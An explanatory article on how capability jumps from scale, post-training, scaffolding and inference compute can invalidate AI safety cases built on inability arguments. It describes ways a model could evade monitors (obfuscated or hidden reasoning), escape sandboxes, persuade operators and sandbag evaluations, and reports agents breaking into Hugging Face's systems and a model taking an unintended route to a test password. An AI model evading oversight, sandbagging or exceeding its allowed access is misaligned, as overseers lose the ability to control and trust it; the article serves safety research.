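# Capability jumps that invalidate several AI safety arguments at once

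## What is an inability argument, and which safeguards depend on one?

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it cannot do what a serious harm would require. A developer may argue, for instance, that a model is too weak to help someone break into a power company's network. Developers also argue that a model could not hide misconduct from the people and software watching it, or escape the computing environment it runs in. A capability jump is a gain in ability between one test and the next that is larger than the safety arguments allowed for. Because each inability argument concerns one model at one level of ability, a jump can make several sound arguments false at once.

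### Safety cases

Inability arguments usually appear in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread to aviation, rail and other industries after a series of accidents led critics to doubt that following fixed design rules made engineers think hard enough about safety.

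A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and its readers start by presuming that the system is unsafe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside testers. The scope includes a buffer for improvements after release, which covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus the gains from additional training that uses over 10% of the computation of the original training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

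Such a document falls short of proof. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible and asks instead for a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Current practice does not yet meet even this standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It is one form of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large bodies of data.

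Feakins and co-authors object that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. In aerospace, they point out, the argument that a system is safe to deploy rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of it. Much of the AI literature relies instead on testers having found nothing wrong at the end. This criticism applies especially to inability arguments, which rest almost entirely on tests of a finished model.

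### The premises of an inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) distinguishes four reasons for thinking an AI system safe, a structure that much later work on AI safety cases has adopted. It illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference). Only the infant is harmless wherever he is, and a true inability argument likewise holds even if somebody copies the model to an unmonitored server and removes every restriction.

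To reach that conclusion, a developer needs six premises:

- A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
- The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for those strategies. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out the strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at these tasks, for example on demonstrations by people.
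- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
- The inability lasts through the deployment window, the period for which the system will run in its intended setting, even if the system learns or somebody modifies it.
- The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and AI systems it stands in for.

These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do tasks that serious harm would require. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, as a test of whether a model could survive and earn money on the internet without human help. Their proxy for breaking into a laboratory's servers is spotting weaknesses in an authentication system when given the relevant information.

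Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it cannot, because one success settles the matter, while a hundred failures may only mean that the testers asked badly. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or training, is therefore important. Testers can have the model write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text produced before it answers or acts. They can add scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps. They can also allow more inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, for example for longer reasoning or more attempts. Clymer and colleagues regarded fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best check available in 2024, but they did not think its assumptions were well understood. For instance, a model might be able to do the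 task by a method that none of the demonstrations contain.

A capability jump most directly affects the premise that the inability will last. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that cannot develop a biological weapon at release but infers the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Better scaffolding can also let a model accomplish more without any change to the model itself, and a red team is unlikely to have found the best scaffolding for any given task. The developer can keep testing after release, but this helps only if the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) remain secure enough for the developer to withdraw it. Or it can leave an evaluation margin, a deliberate gap between the capability level at which a test triggers action and the level judged dangerous.

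Neither remedy makes the argument permanent. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but weak in scalability, because an AI system able to automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. If they are right, inability arguments will eventually fail for every line of increasingly capable models. The practical difficulty is noticing this before a developer relies on an outdated argument to release a model.

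### A worked example: cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows that an apparently simple claim of inability contains many smaller claims. It starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks this down in stages until the claims are narrow enough for evidence to settle.

They first divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks they write out risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to discover or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so evaluators use capture-the-flag exercises instead, where the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. The claim becomes that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level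 of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. To measure this, evaluators could watch people work with the model or let the model attempt the exercises on its own with scaffolding.

Every stage of the argument needs a claim that justifies it. Someone must show that the list of risk models is adequate, that failure on the exercises predicts failure against real infrastructure, and that the scores correspond to what real attackers can do. Goemans and colleagues list known ways the argument can fail, which they call "defeaters". For example, commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the model does badly, or a hostile state may have better fine-tuning data than the evaluators do.

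To save effort, the template tests the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that a model unable to enable basic attacks is unlikely to enable harder ones. This is plausible for human attackers, who mostly learn the basics first, but less secure for a model with uneven skills. Novel attacks are a larger gap, because evaluators cannot test for a method nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, and they concede that harm could occur before the response.

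Goemans and colleagues offer fine-tuning as a defence against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. They reason that a scheming model could not get around fine-tuning without a sudden and significant jump in capabilities, and that the trend across earlier models in the same family can give some evidence against such a jump. The inability argument therefore relies on the assumption that ability grows without large breaks, even when it is applied only to the current model.

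Most developers have not written out their reasoning at this length. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that co-wrote the work, says an inability argument is implicit whenever anyone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. The institute adds that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and possible sandbagging then matter more.

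### Inability to scheme and inability to cause harm

The cyber template mainly concerns people who misuse a model. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, turn to scheming, by which they mean that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They split the probability of a disaster from scheming into three factors:

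P(disaster) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(it causes the disaster, given that it will scheme)

A *scheming inability* argument is meant to show that the first factor is small because the system lacks the situational awareness or reasoning that scheming requires. A *harm inability* argument concerns the last factor, and its claim is that even a system that schemed could not cause the unacceptable outcome, whether or not people tried to stop it. For scheming inability, evaluators test whether a system with a strong incentive to scheme can work out that an overseer is an obstacle and then either pretend to cooperate or evade the overseer. For harm inability, they test skills such as hacking, sabotaging AI research and persuading powerful individuals.

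The distinction matters because one argument can fail while the other still holds. A model might reason well about deceiving its overseers but be poor at hacking. A malicious person could also train a model to insert flaws into software under certain conditions, even if the model could never have devised the plan itself. Balesni and colleagues therefore say that an argument from scheming inability must also assume that a model incapable of scheming will not cause this kind of harm.

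They also grade scheming by how easily an observer could detect it. *Visible* scheming reasoning appears in the model's output in a form that a person or monitoring system can easily recognise. *Obfuscated* reasoning also appears in the output, but in disguise, for example in a code or in words with non-standard meanings. *Hidden* reasoning needs no visible intermediate text. A developer can watch a model that is limited to visible reasoning, so the case for monitoring rests partly on the claim that the model is unable to obfuscate or hide its reasoning.

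### The same premise in monitoring and containment

Monitoring and containment also depend on an inability argument, because they work only if the model cannot get around them. Clymer and colleagues call arguments based on such safeguards control arguments, and build them from the same premises about red teams, proxy tasks and fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues classify control arguments as a form of inability argument. The claim is narrower in this case, since the model only has to be unable to cause the harm with the safeguards in place.

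The wording of a safety case can hide its dependence on an inability argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts a system that is "not capable of causing serious harm" with one that is capable but restricted from using its capabilities. Although the second system is described as capable, the safety case still depends on the claim that it cannot defeat the restriction. The paper's example of incapacity has the opposite problem. It cites training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, but refusal concerns what a model will do, and the model may still be able to carry out those requests.

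In one common form of monitoring, the model reasons in ordinary language while a second system reads the text for dangerous plans. The safety argument assumes that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing such a plan down. Clymer and colleagues list three ways the argument could fail: the model may not need to write the plan, it may hide the plan inside innocent-looking text, or the plan may be too complex for a reader to recognise as dangerous. They propose to test the premise by fine-tuning the model to evade the monitor in each of these ways. If the model succeeds, that would be evidence of a covert capability, the ability to carry out a task without a monitor or tester noticing.

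Monitors that read a model's actions as well as its reasoning depend less on a candid chain of thought. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions together. A model that writes down its intention to cheat on a task is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. Reading actions narrows the inability premise, but the developer must still assume that the model cannot make a harmful action look like ordinary work.

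Containment uses technical measures to limit what a running model can reach, such as a sandbox (a closed-off software environment) or a network with no route to the internet. Clymer and colleagues divide the argument for it into two claims: that the model can affect the world only through a few intended channels, and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. Both claims depend on the model's limited ability. The first fails if the model finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox that gives it another channel. The second can fail if the model uses an intended channel to persuade an operator to help it.

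OpenAI now tests the premise directly. In November 2026, it reported that it combines sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet or contact agents they should be cut off from. These tests are better evidence than a review of the design on paper, but they only cover attackers no stronger than the models that took part. Balesni and colleagues require a red team that is more capable of subverting the safeguards than the system under test, but they know of no reliable way to show that a red team meets this requirement.

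| Safeguard | What the model supposedly cannot do | How developers test the claim | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | Carry out, or help a person carry out, the steps of a serious harm | Proxy tasks, after strong elicitation | The model can complete the harmful steps in realistic conditions |
| Monitoring | Do harm without leaving signs that a monitor would catch | Prompting or training the model to evade the monitor | The model completes a harmful task and the monitor misses it |
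| Containment | Find or use a flaw in its enclosure, or misuse a permitted channel | Attacks on the enclosure by people and by capable models | The model reaches a system or person that the limits should have kept out of reach |

A single gain in planning or programming skill could affect every row. When several safeguards fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

### A lost argument and an actual harm

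An inability argument can fail without anybody coming to harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and that some developers have warned that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their own models. This is the mildest kind of failure, because the claim of inability has lost its support but may still be true. If a test then shows the model performing the dangerous task, the claim is false, but harm still requires that somebody misuse the ability or that the model use it unprompted, and that the remaining safeguards fail.

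OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports one event on each side of this line. In July, OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra "may meet" OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability. This weakened an argument, but at that point it was not evidence of an attack.

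A developer still has to respond when its inability argument weakens. Buhl and colleagues describe a presumption that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe. Under that presumption, a developer who can no longer show inability needs another argument before going ahead. A developer who waited for an incident would instead be presuming the system safe until it had done damage.

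## How do a model's abilities jump, and can a jump be foreseen?

Developers can raise a model's measured ability in four ways: by using more computation in its initial training, giving it more post-training, building better scaffolding around it, or letting it use more computation while it works. The first two change the model's weights, while the other two change only the performance people get from the same weights.

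The difference matters for a safety case because it determines who controls when a jump happens. A developer chooses when to train a model further and can test the result before release. But a customer or an attacker may build better scaffolding months after release, and falling prices can let more people afford a larger inference budget.

### Larger training runs

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, falls as developers add computation, data and parameters. The loss falls so regularly that researchers fit curves, called scaling laws, to small training runs and use them to predict the loss of much larger ones.

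Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Delphi, a series of language models trained with different amounts of computation, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores stayed close to zero until training reached about 10^22 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual calculations of a training run). With ten times that amount, the largest model solved 25.9% of the problems. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the scores of all the smaller models would have predicted about 14%. There was only one model of the largest size, so some of the gap may be luck, but the example shows that a series of near-zero scores reveals little about how the next larger model will score.

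### Post-training

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe its effect on leading AI systems. In 2025, these systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, largely without larger training runs. These figures compare the best systems at two dates, so they do not isolate the effect of post-training on any one model.

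The same article reports that in 2025, the best models' success rate at writing a working exploit for a known software vulnerability in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30%. Bengio and co-authors point out that the coding skill that makes software developers more productive also helps people find and exploit vulnerabilities. An AI developer who trains a model to program better may improve a dangerous ability without intending to.

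Some of this growth is predictable once it is under way. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rate as reinforcement learning continues. The curve rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. Leaving out the earliest part of training made the fits more stable, and most of them begin after about 1,500 hours of processor time. A developer whose model is already on the steep part can estimate where the curve will level off, but the flat beginning provides much less information. The curves also describe problems similar to those in training, and a dangerous ability may be a side effect that nobody is tracking.

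Pretraining loss may give an earlier signal. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), this loss strongly predicted models' performance after reinforcement learning, and did so better than it predicted their performance before. A poor score before reinforcement learning may therefore be weak evidence that a model will remain unable to do a task.

Post-training also makes it hard to distinguish changing a model from eliciting what it can already do, because the weights change but much of the resulting ability may have been there before. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training often brought out latent abilities, so that models trained with similar amounts of computation performed very differently.

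### Scaffolding

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, provide an early and well-documented example. They revisited CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta, whose creators had concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. One group of tests concerns buffer overflows, in which an input too long for its reserved memory spills into adjacent memory and changes what a program does. In the original test, the model was given the program's source code and had to answer with a single string, with no reasoning allowed. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, averaged 5%.

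Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime, which let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger. It also checked automatically whether each solution worked. With Naptime, the same model scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten. The extra attempts explain only a small part of the improvement, because 20 attempts with the original prompt reached 20%.

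The benefit depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older, weaker model, went from 2% to 4% when given one attempt. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to combine so many tool calls without a mistake. A scaffold that adds almost nothing to one model can add 66 percentage points to another, and testing the weaker model would not reveal this. Small changes to the instructions mattered too. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% when given 20 attempts, and up to 72% after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

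Naptime is now dated, and many of today's tests include tools and room for reasoning by default, but scores still differ between scaffolds. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the model on the day it launched. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, run by the ARC Prize foundation. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness (its word for scaffolding) and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

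The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The 62.7% and 99.9% are the best scores under each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. When ARC Prize used the "low" setting for both, the gap was wider, with scores of 17.5% and 98.0%.

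OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect two months earlier. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public version of the games, while the model produced roughly a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra also show a gain.

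Which score is relevant depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and 62.7% is the right figure for that comparison. An inability argument has to hold for any scaffold that an attacker, or the model itself, might plausibly use, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Even a score of 99.9% would not show what the model could do with scaffolds that nobody has built yet.

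### Inference-time compute

With more tokens, a model can test its work and recover from mistakes. *More compute, more capability*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how much this helps with cyberattack tasks. It reports each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation, because AISI has said elsewhere that the longest task in its suite is 12 hours.

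A small token budget first hides a model's ability to do the longest tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens a model used to complete each task with the time a person would need, and found that the two rise roughly in proportion, from thousands of tokens for a minute of human work to millions for an hour. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

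More computation helps on some benchmarks but barely on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on several benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, a tenfold increase added about 12 percentage points on average, though the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, a budget hundreds of times larger added 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling the budget also added only 0.3 points, but the usual budget was already 16 million tokens.

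Feedback accounts for part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. Hacking usually provides this feedback on its own, because an exploit either works or fails. Extra computation is therefore especially likely to improve hacking, the ability that worries many safety teams.

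Extra computation at inference can replace training computation only to a limited extent. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, finds diminishing returns. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation at inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform as well. This makes the jump more expensive, but a state or a large criminal group might be willing to pay for it for one valuable target.

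### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. On a simple arithmetic test, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs.

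In one test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its creators suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective. Google later trained a much larger model without significant changes to the architecture, and it beat chance. This should worry anyone who relies on an inability argument, because a reasonable explanation of why one model cannot do something may not hold for the next.

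Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blame the way researchers keep score. Suppose that a model's chance of getting a single token right improves smoothly with size, and call that chance *p*. If an answer counts only when all *L* of its tokens are right, then

P(whole answer correct) ≈ *p*^*L*

The chance of getting a long answer entirely right stays near zero over a wide range of *p*, the chance of getting each part right, and then climbs steeply. A small test set makes the jump look even more sudden, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

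Schaeffer and colleagues checked the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Testing with more questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks.

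Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They agreed that strict scoring can hide gradual progress, and showed that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores were still flat. But they considered scoring at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on tasks where the model only has to choose a category, and they could not predict from the smoothly falling loss when the score would rise.

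The dispute matters less for safety than it first appears. Serious harms are often all-or-nothing. An attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to reach a database has not reached it. In such cases, the strict score tracks the danger. Schaeffer and colleagues' paper is most useful here as advice on measurement. Evaluators who also use a gradual score, which records partial progress, get a warning because they can see a model approaching an ability while its success rate is still zero.

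### How small gains per step add up

The same formula applies to work that takes many steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps, a model must get every one right, and success at each step is independent of the others. A model that is 90% reliable at each step has a 0.90^32, or about 3%, chance of completing the task. At 99% reliability per step, the chance is 0.99^32, or about 72%. The table extends the calculation to shorter and longer tasks.

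| Reliability per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 78% | 38% | 5% |
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Raising an AI's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% removes nine out of ten errors, and errors limit how long a task it can complete. In this simple model, halving the error rate about doubles the number of steps the AI can complete with a given chance of success. If the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace, the length of tasks it can complete grows exponentially.

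A small gain in reliability per step can also bring different tasks within reach at about the same time. A model is more likely than not to complete a 20-step task once its reliability per step passes 96.6%. The threshold is 97.9% for a 32-step task and 98.3% for a 40-step task. Breaking into a network, getting out of a sandbox and carrying out a covert plan all require reading instructions correctly, writing code that runs, and noticing when something has gone wrong. If one general skill largely determines reliability in all three, a model may cross three danger thresholds within a single generation, even though its reliability per step rose by less than two percentage points.

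Real tasks break these assumptions in ways that can make success more or less likely than the table suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that even the tokens of an answer are not independent. An agent can often notice an error and try again, which raises its chance of success. But a model may lack a skill the task requires, and then it fails at the same step every time, however reliable it is elsewhere. In that case, the jump comes when it acquires the skill. The calculation shows that smooth progress can produce a sudden result, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

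### Later findings on sudden change

Later experiments suggest that some abilities do arrive abruptly, and partly by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights. They taught the models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many model sizes, some models did well, others did badly, and few fell in between.

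As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but a single series of models could still jump if one run fell in the low group and the next, from a slightly larger model, fell in the high group. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one based on loss, and the two groups remained, so scoring alone cannot explain these jumps. The result also challenges the opposing view, because models smaller than the size at which a series jumps may be able to learn the skill.

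They found a similar pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting its last layer and retraining it 80 times on the same mix of data. The smaller version could answer multiple-choice questions after some runs and scored close to zero after the others. The larger version consistently learned to answer them. However, the models were mostly learning the answer format, and resetting one layer takes less compute than training from scratch but only approximates it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appeared abruptly and at random within single training runs, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for a task. Its models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

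Nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times, so it is unclear how much chance affects abilities at that scale. If it does affect them, a developer's record of earlier models is a weaker guide than it looks, because each model comes from a single training run that could have turned out differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. That is a fair reading of the evidence, since Schaeffer and colleagues explained many of the original examples but did not show that warning signs will precede every dangerous ability.

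### What the steady trends promise

People who doubt that jumps are a serious problem can point to the overall record, which is regular. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that the best models complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also tracks the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, which AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported as doubling every 4.2 months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

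Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch gave the rate since September 2024 as 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with Astra 13 months later, a similar pace.

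The index stayed close to a straight line even as developers adopted new training methods, built better scaffolds and spent far more on inference over the same period, which strengthens the case for steady progress. Even Bengio and colleagues, who worry that policy cannot keep up, describe progress as quick and steady. On the steady-progress view, a developer can plan for next year's model by extending the line, and most surprises come from weak tests or careless scoring.

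This regularity gives a developer a reasonable estimate of how much more capable the next model will be overall, and so how soon to test again. But an average over many tasks can rise steadily even when scores on the individual tasks do not. If each benchmark follows its own S-shaped curve and the steep parts come at different times, the average looks smooth. AISI even found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

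Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how far one ability can depart from the average. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, both with the official harness. In September, ARC Prize measured 62.7% for Astra with its Standard harness. A safety case that depended on models being unable to learn unfamiliar games would have failed within one product generation, while the general trend in Epoch's index showed nothing unusual.

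Trends can also change, and analysts recognise the change only afterwards. AISI had estimated that the 80% time horizon on its own suite of cyberattack tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. It then reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had significantly outperformed that trend, and it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The trend also depends on how many tokens a model can use per task. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted line is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

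Finally, a capability jump can happen even when the trend is steady, because whether growth counts as a jump depends on how much the safety argument allowed for. If time horizons double every 89 days, they will grow about fourfold between tests that are six months apart. A safety case that allowed for only a twofold increase would then fail.

### Forecasting a particular ability

A safety case needs a separate forecast for each dangerous ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to forecast performance on individual tasks and concludes that this remains hard even with carefully chosen scores. The most promising recent method, from van Adrichem and colleagues, addresses the problem that a series of zero scores shows no trend to extrapolate.

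They make a test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. Small models that fail without help begin to succeed with it. When the researchers revealed half the words, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%, although without hints the series stayed near zero until about 10^22. They then fit a single curve to all the results. In its simplest form it is

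accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the three β values come from the data. To predict how a larger model will do alone, they enter its computation for C and set H to zero. Using only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's computation, they predicted the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they report, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

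This is good evidence that some jumps from scale are foreseeable. The method would be harder to apply to a dangerous ability, because it needs a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints. Evaluators can write solutions for known kinds of attack but not for ones nobody has invented, and a developer at the frontier may have no stronger model. The main results also leave out benchmarks on which no model in the family succeeded unaided, so they provide little evidence of how often the method would raise a false alarm. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect hints to help with long tasks that a model does on its own, but they have not yet shown this.

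The method also covers only jumps that come from scaling. It compares models that differ in size but share a training recipe, whereas new post-training changes the recipe and a new scaffold changes what every model in the family can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had such changes in mind when they argued, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that evaluations cannot predict discontinuous progress. Many safety frameworks assume that a model will show milder precursor abilities before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart reply that a better elicitation method could raise both at once, leaving no warning. The hinting results weaken their claim where developers only scale up a known recipe, but not in cases like Naptime, where the jump came when somebody wrote better software around an existing model.

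## What does a jump do to dangerous-capability tests?

A dangerous-capability test shows the least that a model can do, which evaluators call a lower bound. If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, it can break into networks of that kind. An inability argument needs an upper bound, the most that the model could do for any user, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that today's tests cannot provide one.

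### Why a failed task is weak evidence

Suppose a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts. A model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the tester cannot confidently claim a rate much below 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More attempts would narrow the estimate, but only for that task, prompt and scaffold. Repeating the original buffer-overflow test would not have shown what GPT-4 Turbo could do with Project Naptime's scaffold.

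The task may also be a poor stand-in for the harm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if nobody could do the harm without the skill being tested. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was supposed to recover a password by exploiting faulty encryption. Instead, it found the password by capturing data on its way to a logging service that the testers had left exposed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A model that was bad at breaking encryption might have done the same.

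Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can learn from the material in front of it while it works. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might therefore learn what it lacks and complete the whole task.

Some failures are still more informative than others. A model that cannot do a simplified version of an attack, even with hints and good tools, is probably a long way from doing the real one. But a jump matters most when a model is already close to the danger threshold, which is when a failure is least reassuring.

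### Whether a warning comes in time

Developers also use tests to predict whether future models will be safe. If a model lacks the expected precursors to dangerous abilities, they assume that a slightly more capable model will be safe too. Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways this can turn out.

A test is meant to detect the precursor to a dangerous capability early enough for the developer to add safeguards before any model becomes dangerous. In some cases, the precursor plausibly does come first. For instance, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door, although Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet prove this rigorously.

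The gap between precursor and danger may be smaller than expected, however, so that models cross it between two tests. Suppose that crossing the gap takes a time *g*, that tests are a longer time *t* apart, and that the precursor is equally likely to appear at any point between them. Then

P(a test detects the precursor before the danger arrives) = *g* / *t*

With a gap of three months and tests every six months, the developer gets a warning half the time. If a jump shortens the gap to one month, the chance of a warning falls to one in six, even though the developer has kept to its timetable. Both figures are correct only if the test always detects a precursor when one is present.

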